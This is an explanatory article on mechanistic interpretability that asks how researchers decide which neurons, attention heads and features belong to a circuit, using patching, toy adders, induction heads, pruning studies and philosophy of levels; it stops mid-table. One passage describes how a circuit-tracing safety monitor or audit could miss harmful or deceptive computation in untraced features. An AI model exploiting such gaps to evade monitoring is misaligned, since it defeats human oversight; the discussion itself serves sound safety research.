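# Deciding what belongs to a circuit in a neural network, and at what level

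## Circuits, their parts and the question of membership

In an artificial neural network, a circuit is a set of parts, with the connections between them, that together produce a stated behaviour. Researchers use the idea in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. For instance, a researcher may want to know how a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Every block of the model runs on every prompt, but much of what the blocks compute on this one has little to do with the Colosseum's location. The researcher therefore has to decide which parts belong in the explanation. The candidate parts, called units, range from single neurons to whole blocks of the network.

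### Neurons, layers and the blocks of a transformer

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight (a number set during training), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The output of this function is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function, the ReLU, replaces any negative sum with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers that run in order, so a neuron can use only what earlier layers have computed and can affect only later ones.

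Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that adds some structure to this picture. The model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps for each token position and to which every block adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as

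h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the starting vector, and Attn_k and MLP_k are what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer k have added. The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: each block reads from the stream by one linear transformation and writes back to it by another. What a block adds stays there unless a later block cancels it, so a unit in layer 2 can feed a unit in layer 20 directly, whatever lies between them. After the last layer the model converts the sum into logits, one score for each token that might come next.

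An attention head moves information from one token position to another. It computes weights over the current and earlier positions, forms a weighted mix of the information it reads there, and adds a transformed version of that mix to the residual stream at the current position. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can remove one head without affecting the others in the same layer.

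An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It computes

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the stream vector h into a longer list, the nonlinear function σ acts on each entry, and W₂ brings the result back to the stream's size. The terms b₁ and b₂ are constants learned along with the weights. The entries of the longer list are the transformer's neurons. A typical block has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues. A neuron is therefore part of an MLP block and not of any attention head, although a head is much larger than a neuron.

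### Features

The parts of an architecture, such as its neurons, do not always correspond to anything a person can name. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image-classification network, and found many neurons with a plain meaning, such as curve detectors that each respond to curves in one orientation. They also describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, but does not seem to detect anything that cats and cars share.

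Because of neurons like that one, researchers often work with features instead. A feature is an internal variable that represents a property of the input. It is sometimes a single neuron, but often a direction in activation space, or a weighted combination of many neurons. For example, if two neurons have activations a and b, the combination 0.6a + 0.8b may track cars better than either activation alone. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation to predict the presence of a concept and to be causally relevant to it, so that raising or lowering the activation changes what the model does. One suspected reason that features often don't match single neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

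### Where the idea of a circuit came from

*Zoom In* also started the circuits programme. Olah's team, then at OpenAI, made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim.

Their evidence for circuits was more concrete. In InceptionV1, the weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation form a five-by-five grid. The positive weights lie along the shape of a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later one. To check this reading, they set weights by hand to match it, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones. The curve circuit spans two layers, while a circuit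 for dog heads spans four. The dog-head circuit has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other, followed by neurons that respond to either.

Olah and colleagues acknowledged that both accounts leave things out. The curve detectors have a long tail of smaller connections to other features, and some parts of a dog's head influence the later detectors without going through the left and right pathways. The essay contains no rule for deciding whether those connections belong to the circuit.

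Definitions have since become more general. Barez and colleagues represent a model's computation as a directed graph without loops and define a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes and edges jointly contribute to a particular computation or behaviour. A node can be an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron or a feature. An edge represents information flowing from one node to another. (In the 2020 glossary, edges join only adjacent layers, which would not suit a transformer because its residual stream also connects non-adjacent layers.) In the notation of *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the whole graph is G = (N, E) and the circuit is C = (N_C, E_C), with N_C ⊆ N and E_C ⊆ E. A dataset of inputs and outputs specifies the behaviour, because a task such as addition is a human concept with no formal specification.

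Some recent definitions require more than that each component contribute to the behaviour. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) requires the subgraph to be sufficient to produce the behaviour. This changes which components belong to the circuit. Suppose two heads do the same job and either could do it alone. Both contribute, but a circuit with only one of them may already be sufficient, so a researcher who tests only for sufficiency can leave the other out.

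### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether a unit contributes, researchers interfere with it and measure the output. They need a prompt and a score. Take "The Colosseum is in", and let the score M be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends a logit difference of this kind, partly because it can also detect units that push towards the wrong answer. Suppose that M is 5 when nobody interferes. (The figures in this example are invented.)

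Ablation removes a unit's contribution. For example, a researcher runs the prompt with the output of one MLP block set to zero and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. If M drops from 5 to 3, the block's effect is 2. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice, since an activation of zero has no special meaning in most parts of the network, and many researchers instead use the unit's average over a dataset or its value on another input.

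Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a second landmark:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the output of the block.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the block's output with the saved one.
3. Compute M for the patched run and compare it with the original.

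If M falls from 5 to −1, "Paris" becomes the more likely answer and the effect is 6. Both procedures calculate the effect as the score of the normal run minus the score of the run with the replacement. They overlap, because an ablation that replaces the unit's value with its value on another input is also a patch.

The replacement activation determines what the experiment can find. While the model processes the Colosseum prompt, its activations carry the information that the text is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it states a fact about a location. Zeroing a unit removes whichever of these the unit carries. A patch from the Louvre run changes the landmark but keeps the language and sentence form, while a patch from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would test for the language. However, patching misses units that do the same thing on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example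 of a model that names the country that Angela Merkel or Joe Biden leads. Patching between the two prompts finds the units that distinguish the leaders, but not units that only establish that the answer is a country.

### What makes a unit a member

A researcher who can measure effects still needs a criterion for which units belong to the circuit for a given behaviour. One shortcut is to assign each behaviour its own band of layers and count every unit in that band as a member. This can seem natural because early layers of a vision network detect edges and curves, while later layers detect dog heads. Another shortcut is to use size, treating large blocks as the real parts of the mechanism and single neurons as detail.

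A toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows why neither layer nor size can determine membership. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Heimersheim and Nanda stipulate that nothing else in the model matters, though they point out that real circuits are messier. The head and the neuron are in different layers and differ greatly in size. The other neurons in the neuron's layer are the same size as it, but none of them belongs to the circuit. The criterion is instead whether a part of the network contributes to the behaviour, as both the head and the neuron do.

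*MechRL* (2026) lists three steps in the usual workflow for finding a circuit: choose a behaviour and a metric for it, fix the granularity of the graph, and prune whatever the behaviour does not need. Only the pruning step decides which individual units stay, but the earlier choices limit what it can return. If the graph's nodes are heads and whole MLP blocks, for example, a search can at best identify the block containing the "Prize" neuron, not the neuron itself. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a finding that merely paraphrasing the prompts can also change the result, with one common search method returning markedly different circuits for the same behaviour.

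### Why a missed member matters

People look for circuits partly so that they can change a model's behaviour. An editor changes the weights of the units that store a false or dangerous association, but if the list of units is incomplete, the behaviour may survive. In the best-studied example, the model must identify an indirect object. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", it should answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues mapped a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Its key members include name mover heads. When a researcher ablates one of them, backup heads that normally do little start to perform its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate by McGrath and colleagues that such backups make up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. An editor who knew only about the name movers would switch them off and find much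 of the behaviour intact.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures the effect of this omission with an incompleteness score, where a lower score means the circuit stays closer to the full model when both undergo the same ablation. The GPT-2 small circuit scored 0.47 without the backups and 0.24 after the addition of eight heads found by a new search method. The circuit as previously documented scored 0.30. These results cover one task in one small model, and a better score for the group does not prove that each of the eight heads belongs. Still, the circuit without the backups was a poor guide to what the model does under intervention, which matters for editing because an edit is an intervention.

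A circuit can look adequate on a model's correct answers and still lack units that help explain its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) restored selected heads that the published indirect-object circuit leaves out. The circuit then came substantially closer to reproducing the model's exact wrong answers, while keeping most of the right ones.

Monitoring can also fail when the traced circuit is incomplete. Barez and colleagues sketch a monitor that traces a circuit of features as a model writes, and stops the model when features for explosives activate features for potassium nitrate. If the harmful text arises through features that the traced circuit omits, the monitor won't stop the model. They also imagine an audit that covers 30 per cent of a model's computations and reports no circuit for deception, though one could exist in the other 70 per cent. Including too many units in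 a circuit also causes problems, because editing a unit that contributes nothing to the behaviour still changes whatever else that unit does.

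## Why layer and size do not decide membership

People use the word "level" for three rankings of a network's units. A neuron may count as lower than an attention head because it is smaller. An edge detector may count as lower than a dog-head detector because it comes earlier in the network. And a neuron may count as lower than a circuit because it is one of the circuit's working parts. Only the last ranking is relevant to membership, but the three are easy to confuse, which is probably why layer and size seem like plausible ways to decide it.

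### Three questions about levels

Craver, in *Levels*, an essay on the word's many uses in science and philosophy, separates such rankings with three questions. What kinds of thing does the ranking cover? What makes one of them higher than another? What puts two of them at the same rank? For a neural network, the answers come out like this:

| | Size levels | Order of processing | Compositional levels |
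|---|---|---|---|
| What the ranking covers | Units of any kind | Units of any kind | The activity of a whole and the activities of its parts |
| What makes one higher | It has more weights | It runs later | The lower one is a part of it and contributes to what it does |
| What puts two at the same rank | Roughly equal size | They run at the same stage | Only a partial answer exists |

A transformer's layer numbers don't show the order of processing within a layer. In most designs, a layer's attention heads run before its MLP block, so a head can feed a neuron with the same layer number.

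Craver calls compositional levels "levels of mechanisms". In his main example, a rat learns its way through a maze, and a brain region called the hippocampus forms a map of the maze. Changes in the connections between hippocampal cells help to form the map, and certain receptor molecules help to produce those changes. Each activity is part of the one before it and contributes to it. Philosophers call this kind of contribution constitutive relevance. A part inside the whole that contributes nothing to the activity in question is not at any level of that mechanism.

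These ranks hold only within one mechanism. On Craver's account, it makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus is higher or lower than some part of the kidney, because neither helps the other do its work. A hippocampal cell is far smaller than a kidney but is not at a lower compositional level. Likewise, a neuron in GPT-2 small has about 1,500 weights and an attention head has about 197,000, but the neuron is not at a lower level than the head.

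Size and composition tend to correspond, since a part cannot be larger than the whole that contains it. Craver regards this order of size as a by-product of the part-whole relation, not as its definition.

He also gives "same level" very little meaning. Two things can share a compositional level only if both are components of the same mechanism and neither is a component of the other. The attention head and the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit meet this condition, even though they differ in layer and size. But the condition doesn't help researchers find a circuit's members, because they must establish that both units belong to the circuit before they can apply it.

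### A half adder made of two neurons

A half adder adds two binary digits, a and b, and returns a sum digit and a carry digit. For 1 + 1 the answer in binary is 10, so the sum digit is 0 and the carry is 1. Two ReLU neurons in a single layer are enough:

h1 = relu(a + b)

h2 = relu(a + b − 1)

sum = h1 − 2·h2

carry = h2

The neuron h1 counts the ones in the input. h2 has an activation of 1 only if both inputs are 1, and it then cancels the 2 that h1 contributes to the sum. The table gives the two outputs for every input, first with the network intact and then with each neuron set to zero.

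| a, b | h1, h2 | Intact: sum, carry | h1 set to zero: sum, carry | h2 set to zero: sum, carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Setting h1 to zero makes the sum wrong on three of the four inputs but leaves the carry correct on all of them. Setting h2 to zero makes both outputs wrong for 1 + 1. Both neurons therefore belong to the circuit for the sum, and only h2 belongs to the circuit for the carry. Zeroing is just one test of relevance, but its result here agrees with the equations, since h1 does not appear in the formula for the carry.

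Neither layer nor size could have given this answer. The neurons h1 and h2 are in the same layer and are equally large, since each has two input weights and a constant (zero for h1), so any rule based only on layer and size would have to treat them alike. Activation strength would also be misleading, because on the input 1, 1, h1 has twice the activation of h2 but plays no role in the carry.

Membership also depends on which inputs the behaviour covers. If a and b were never both 1, h2 would always be zero, and the sum would need only h1.

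### A circuit that has to cross layers

Some circuits cannot fit in one layer at all. The standard example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues described in small transformers that have two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. It continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Suppose that a passage mentions "Marie Curie" and, some lines later, reaches "Marie" again. The circuit predicts "Curie" in two steps (assuming, for simplicity, that each name is one token):

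1. At the first "Curie", a head in the first layer attends to the position just before it. This previous-token head adds to the residual stream at "Curie" the information that the preceding token was "Marie".
2. At the second "Marie", a head in the second layer attends to positions whose stream carries the information "preceded by Marie". It finds "Curie" there and raises the logit for that token. This is the induction head.

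The induction head depends on the previous-token head's output. Since heads in the same layer run in parallel, the two must be in different layers. A researcher who assigned the behaviour to a single layer would always leave out one of them. Size doesn't distinguish them either, because all heads in the model are the same size.

Layer order also differs in kind from compositional order. The previous-token head affects the induction head, as an earlier event affects a later one. Neither head affects the copying of "Curie" in that way, because what they do is part of the copying. Craver points out that it is awkward to talk of causes between levels when the levels are wholes and their parts, though not when they are things of different sizes. An earlier layer can therefore supply information to a later one without being part of it.

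### What happens when researchers remove weights and layers

A unit's size can be a very poor guide to how much damage removing it will do, as two results from 2024 show in language models.

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero in Meta's Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights. They measured the model's accuracy on seven standard tasks and its perplexity, a score for how poorly it predicts text. For comparison, they kept this "super weight" and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight.

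| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14% | 1,211.11 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its large activation restored | 50.09% | 720.57 |

The super weight is in the matrix that writes an early MLP block's result back to the residual stream. It multiplies an already large activation, creating an enormous entry in the stream that keeps the same magnitude through all the later layers. Restoring this entry recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy (last row of the table), so it explains only part of the effect. Yu and colleagues also tested the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is". The intact model assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0 per cent.

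A single weight can therefore be indispensable to a model. But removing this one hurts performance on every task the researchers tried, so the experiment gives little reason to place it in the circuit for any particular task. It may be closer to a general requirement for producing text. Its layer doesn't help much in deciding membership either. Yu and colleagues list a super weight in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, even though they describe super weights as always lying in an early layer.

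Later work confirmed the original cases but made the general claim less certain. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the weights that Yu's team had listed for five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951. They then zeroed the two largest weights they had identified in each of five other models, with almost no effect. One of those models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has larger top weights than OLMo-1B, with a magnitude of 1.20 compared to 0.83.

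Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are not universal, but their evidence is too weak to show this. Yu's team found super weights by looking for spikes in activation, while the second group of models was searched only by magnitude, which may have missed super weights in those models. The comparison does show that magnitude is a poor way to find the important weights.

Other weights may be able to perform a super weight's role. In the forum post *Superweight Surgery*, an experimenter deleted a super weight from OLMo-1B and trained a small patch to repair the model. The patch recovered around 93 per cent of the lost performance, reportedly through a different set of weights that perform the role together. This is an informal result from one model.

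At the other end of the scale, researchers have removed whole layers. This can work because each layer only adds to the residual stream. With f_ℓ for what layer ℓ computes, the stream after that layer is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + f_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

If a researcher deletes layer ℓ−1, layer ℓ receives the older vector instead:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−2) + f_ℓ(h_(ℓ−2))

This does little harm if the two vectors were almost the same to begin with, in other words if the deleted layer had added very little. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this idea to choose which layers to cut. For each block of n layers they measured the angle between the vector that enters it and the vector that leaves it:

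d = (1/π) · arccos( h_ℓ · h_(ℓ+n) / (‖h_ℓ‖ ‖h_(ℓ+n)‖) )

They averaged d over many texts, using the vectors at the last token of each. They then deleted the block with the smallest average and, in most experiments, trained the model briefly to repair the join.

Llama-2-70B has 80 layers with close to a billion weights each. Gromov and colleagues could remove up to roughly half of the layers before accuracy collapsed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The limit was lower for other models, at about 35 per cent for Mistral-7B, 25 per cent for Phi-2 and 20 per cent for the Qwen family. Further training to repair the damage helped only modestly on MMLU, so it does not explain most of the models' tolerance for losing layers.

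Zeroing one weight in Llama-7B ruined the model, while deleting tens of billions of weights from a larger related model barely lowered its exam score. The two experiments used different models and tests, so the comparison is loose, but the number of weights removed differed by a factor of billions, which is large enough for a loose comparison to be useful.

The deleted layers are still useful for some tasks. In the same study, any amount of pruning made Llama-2-70B worse on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers that the intact models had written. A Llama model kept nearly 90 per cent of its original performance on classification tasks, but only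 63.4 per cent on tasks where it had to write out a solution. Full retraining on maths problems raised the pruned Llama's GSM8K score from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, still below the intact model's 79.3.

Shrestha and colleagues also removed one layer at a time. This mostly left summarisation intact, but removing particular layers sharply reduced performance on maths and coding. To check whether the model had lost arithmetic or only the ability to write out long answers, they gave 200 short problems, such as (7 + 5) − 6, to Llama-3.1-8B and scored only the first token of each answer. Accuracy still fell substantially when they removed layers near the middle. Removing layer 23 from a Qwen model made unbalanced parentheses much more common in its code.

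A layer can thus be essential for arithmetic but not for summarising, just as h1 is essential for the sum but not for the carry. These experiments removed all the heads and neurons in the layer together, so they do not show which ones were responsible.

### What layer and size do tell

Because a unit can affect only what runs after it, its layer rules out some connections. If a proposed circuit needs a connection from layer 9 to layer 4 within a single pass through the network, the proposal is wrong. (When a model writes text, each token it produces becomes part of the next input, so a late unit can influence early ones on the following pass.)

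A rearranged half adder shows how far this goes. Keep h1 where it is, but move the other neuron to a second layer and let it read h1 instead of the inputs:

h2 = relu(h1 − 1)

The network gives the same answers as before, because h1 equals a + b. But setting h1 to zero now makes h2 zero as well, so the carry for 1 + 1 comes out wrong. In this version, h1 belongs to the carry circuit. The second layer made it possible for h2 to read h1, and that new connection changed h1's membership. If the designer had moved h2 to the second layer but kept it reading a and b directly, h1 would have stayed outside the circuit.

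Size sets limits too. An attention head cannot be part of a neuron, and some behaviours are too complex for a single unit of a given size. For example, no single ReLU neuron can compute the sum digit. If raising either input alone increases the neuron's output, raising both increases it further, whereas the sum digit has to return to zero when both are raised. A circuit for the sum digit that contains only one such neuron is therefore missing something. These limits narrow the search but don't determine which of the remaining units are members.

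Depth can also be evidence about what a unit does. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers are important for storing knowledge and deeper ones for computations such as mathematical reasoning, because removing deep layers hurt performance on maths but not on factual questions. This pattern is a reasonable starting point for a search, but it has exceptions. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers, arithmetic depended on deeper layers in Qwen but on middle layers in Llama, where some deeper layers made little difference.

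Gromov and colleagues point out that changing a shallow layer alters the input of every later layer, so deleting a shallow layer should generally do more damage than deleting a deep one. Some of the apparent importance of early layers may therefore come from how many later layers depend on their output, regardless of what the early layers compute, which makes it harder to infer function from depth.

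### Other accounts of levels

One long tradition gives size a larger role in defining levels than Craver does. In 1958 the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided the world into six strata, from elementary particles up to societies, each with its own science. William Wimsatt replaced these strata in 1976 with a branching tree and a list of features that levels typically have. Craver reports ten of these features, including size, composition, and being "local maxima of regularity and predictability" at different size scales. Wimsatt did not require every feature to be present in every case.

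If regularities do cluster at certain sizes, then size can help a researcher decide where to look for explanations. It may be hard to summarise what a neuron does if it responds to both cat faces and cars, while a larger unit that includes it behaves simply. That would be a good reason to look for explanations at the larger size. Craver objects that the features on Wimsatt's list belong to different uses of the word "level" and do not reliably go together. Astrophysicists study much larger things than economists do, but astrophysics is not considered the higher-level science.

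Neural networks give some support to this objection. On Wimsatt's list, causes act mostly between things at the same level, but in the "Nobel Peace" circuit a whole attention head feeds a single neuron. Wimsatt's idea is therefore more useful for choosing which units to examine than for deciding which of them belong to the circuit.

Markus Eronen goes further than Craver and would do without levels. Dewey (2024), in *Anatomy's role in mechanistic explanations of organism behaviour*, quotes Eronen's complaint that Craver's account merely labels whole mechanisms as higher and their components as lower. For Eronen, an explanation in neuroscience has many levels only in the sense that it refers to things at several stages of composition and at several scales, so composition and scale can replace the notion of levels.

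Eronen has a point about the word "level". Saying that h2 is "at a lower level" than the adder adds nothing to saying that h2 is a working part of the adder. But the dispute makes no difference to membership. In Eronen's terms, h1 and h2 have the same scale, and only h2 is a component of the mechanism for the carry. Craver's account gives the same result.

Dewey defends a kind of level that Craver's account leaves out. Dewey's example is the barn owl, which can turn its head towards a sound in complete darkness. A sound from 30 degrees to the right reaches the right ear 66 microseconds before it reaches the left. Dewey follows this signal through ten working parts. The shape of the head converts direction into a time delay, hair cells in the ears convert vibration into electrical signals, and a pair of nuclei in the brainstem convert the delay into a position on a map. A small region of the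 midbrain then separates the true position from false ones, and other parts convert that position into a neck movement.

None of the ten is a component of another, so in Craver's sense they are all at the same level. But they span seven anatomical levels, from the whole animal through organs and nuclei down to a cluster of neurons inside a nucleus. The signal moves down through these levels to the cluster, then back up to the moving animal.

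Dewey argues that this path explains why the owl re-encodes the same information so many times, which is puzzling if we look only at the chain of causes. The signal has to cross a noisy region on its way to the muscles, and a signal held by a few neurons survives noise better than one spread over many. Dewey holds that information can move down only a level or two at a time, which is why the descent takes seven steps, compared with three for the way back up.

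Dewey argues plausibly that position can explain how a mechanism is organised. Position might similarly explain why some behaviours take many layers of a transformer. But the argument rests on one animal and one task, and Dewey admits to cherry-picking the example and declines to generalise from it.

Anatomical level also doesn't decide which parts belong. Dewey selects the ten parts by what each does to the signal, such as converting it into another form or discarding information that the task doesn't need. The signal also reaches the optic tectum, a midbrain area with a striking map of its own, but Dewey excludes it because in the dark it encodes the direction in the same way as the region before it. Dewey assigns the parts to anatomical levels only after selecting them, and argues that the work has to be done in that order.

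## Stating the behaviour and choosing the candidate units

Before testing any unit, a researcher has to decide which behaviour the circuit should explain and which kinds of unit can belong to it. Both decisions affect the result. In published experiments, changing the metric added a head to the detected circuit, and switching from whole blocks to neurons reversed the conclusion about whether circuits are task-specific.

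### A mechanism is always a mechanism of something

The half adder's two neurons contain two circuits, one for the sum and one for the carry, so we have to say which digit we want to explain before we can list the parts of "the mechanism". The biologist Stuart Kauffman made this argument about living things in 1971. He held that a view of what a system is doing determines both what there is to explain and what counts as a part. On his account, a portion of the system is a part if it and some of its effects fit together with the other proposed parts to make the system behave as described.

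An explanation of a behaviour needs to include only some of a component's effects. A heart pumps blood and also makes a sound. Only the pumping belongs in an explanation of circulation, but the sound is essential to explaining how a doctor finds a faulty valve with a stethoscope. In 1996 the philosopher Stuart Glennan made it a rule that a mechanism is always a mechanism of a given phenomenon.

The behaviour "identifying the indirect object" is too vague to test until the researcher specifies a set of prompts, a set of contrast prompts, a metric and the token positions. Each of these choices affects which units can turn out to belong to the circuit.

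### Prompts and contrast prompts

A patch from "The Louvre is in" to "The Colosseum is in" finds units that process the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest another pair, "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of". The landmark is the same in both of these prompts, so the patch finds units that determine which fact about it the model retrieves. Both experiments concern the location of the Colosseum, but a unit that only carries the landmark's identity can appear in the results of the first and not the second.

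They give a longer list of contrast prompts for the indirect-object task. Shortened to its names, the original prompt is "John and Mary … John", and the answer is "Mary". The table shows four possible contrast prompts, shortened in the same way.

| Contrast prompt | What changes | What a patch can find |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | The answer is Alice, still the second name | Units that carry the names |
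| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is John, the first name | Units that carry the answer's identity or its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is John, still the second name | Units that carry the answer's identity, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Units that respond to the repetition |

A unit that detects only that some name has occurred twice responds the same way to the original prompt and the first three contrasts. Patching with those prompts would miss it, even though the model may need the repetition to identify the giver.

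Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with narrow contrasts, because they show what each unit tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of prompts the researcher used.

One grammatical rule can cover several behaviours. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) traced how two language models make a verb agree with its subject in four types of sentence. Their circuit for agreement across a relative clause ("The girls that the teacher sees have") overlapped substantially with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars have"). It overlapped less with the circuit for simple sentences such as "The parents are". A researcher who studied only simple sentences would therefore be claiming too much by reporting a circuit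 for "subject-verb agreement".

### Metrics and token positions

Changing the metric can change which units count as part of the circuit, even if the prompts stay the same. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports an example from the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The researchers altered the repeated name in 500 prompts, which changed the right answer. They ran the model on the altered prompts and restored each attention head's activation, one head at a time, to its value on the original prompt. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

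The known circuit for this task includes two negative name movers, heads that lower the score of the right answer. The researchers detected one of them when they used the probability of the right answer as the metric, and both when they used the logit difference. The choice of metric did not change how many ordinary name movers or induction heads they detected.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains how probabilities can hide heads that demote an answer. Such a head gives the answer an unusually low logit, but low and average logits can both turn into probabilities near zero. Suppose a model has to choose between "Mary" and "John", and the logit for "Mary" is already 5 lower, which gives "Mary" a probability of about 0.7 per cent. If a head lowers that logit by another 2, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent, a change of only 0.6 of a percentage point.

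The method of altering the prompts also changed the results. When the researchers added random noise to the repeated name's vector instead of replacing the name, and kept probability as the metric, they no longer detected any of the three main name movers. They did detect one of two duplicate-token heads, which respond to repeated names and had not shown up before. But the noise also made a duplicate-token head appear to hurt performance, although earlier evidence suggests it helps. The researchers suspect noise pushes the model into states it never reaches on real text, and they recommend replacing the name.

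None of these settings recovered the whole circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped with more targeted experiments and a good deal of manual inspection. A head may therefore belong to the circuit even if one metric fails to detect it.

Token positions matter because a unit can contribute to the behaviour at one position and do something irrelevant at another. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head contributes at the first "Curie", while the induction head contributes at the second "Marie". A researcher who ablated heads only at the last token would find the induction head and miss the previous-token head. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating a feature at each token position as a separate node. They average the feature's effect at each position over the examples if all the sentences follow one template. In ordinary text, where the third word of one sentence has nothing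 to do with the third word of another, they add up the effects across positions before averaging.

### Which units to consider

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of interpretability research, compare the units that researchers use. They look for units that account for a behaviour over the widest range of inputs, use as little of the network as possible, don't account for other behaviours, and stay true to the original model. They exclude the trivial option of treating the whole network as one unit, which would account for all of its behaviour without explaining it.

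Whole attention heads and MLP blocks are the coarsest units in common use. Google's Gemma-2-2B has eight heads and one MLP block in each of its 26 layers, or 234 units in total, which is few enough to patch one by one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse units and then moving to finer ones. Studying heads also shows how information moves between token positions, which studying the neurons in an MLP block cannot do. However, an experiment on a whole block cannot separate its different functions.

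A researcher can divide an attention head into its query, key and value inputs. The head computes its attention weights by comparing a query from the current position with keys from the positions it can attend to. The values are the information it copies from those positions. If the graph has one node for the whole head, an edge into it shows only that an earlier unit affects the head somehow. The search algorithm ACDC allows separate nodes for queries, keys and values, so an edge can show which of these the earlier unit affects. In the induction circuit, separate nodes would show that the previous-token head feeds the induction head's keys, and therefore changes which positions the induction head attends to, not what it copies from them.

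Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 neurons. A search over them can find the "Prize" neuron itself, but a circuit made only of neurons leaves the attention heads unexplained.

Some neurons respond to unrelated things, so researchers also use learned features. These usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are the features, and they are often easier to name than neurons. But the autoencoder isn't part of the original model, and its sum never matches the activation exactly. The difference, called the error term, may contain information that the model uses and that none of the features contain.

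### Blocks recur across examples, but neurons are specific to a task

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers rarely measure whether a circuit accounts only for the behaviour of interest. They tend to assume that a small, accurate circuit will do so. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, none larger than about four billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, questions about an object's colour, and easy and hard science questions. They ran the same procedure once with heads and MLP blocks as the units, and once with neurons:

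1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, score every unit and keep the top 10 per cent. These units are the example's own circuit, C_i.
2. Put every unit that appears in at least half of the examples' circuits into the task circuit, S.
3. Calculate reuse, the average of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|. If an example's circuit has 20 units and 18 of them are in the task circuit, reuse for that example is 90 per cent.
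4. Set the task circuit to zero and measure how far accuracy falls on 200 new examples. Then restore it and do the same with each of the other five tasks' circuits.

The specificity gap is the fall caused by removing the task's own circuit minus the average fall caused by removing the others. If removing addition's circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points. (These figures are invented.)

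The study used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both use gradients to estimate what patching each unit would do. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in an activation.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
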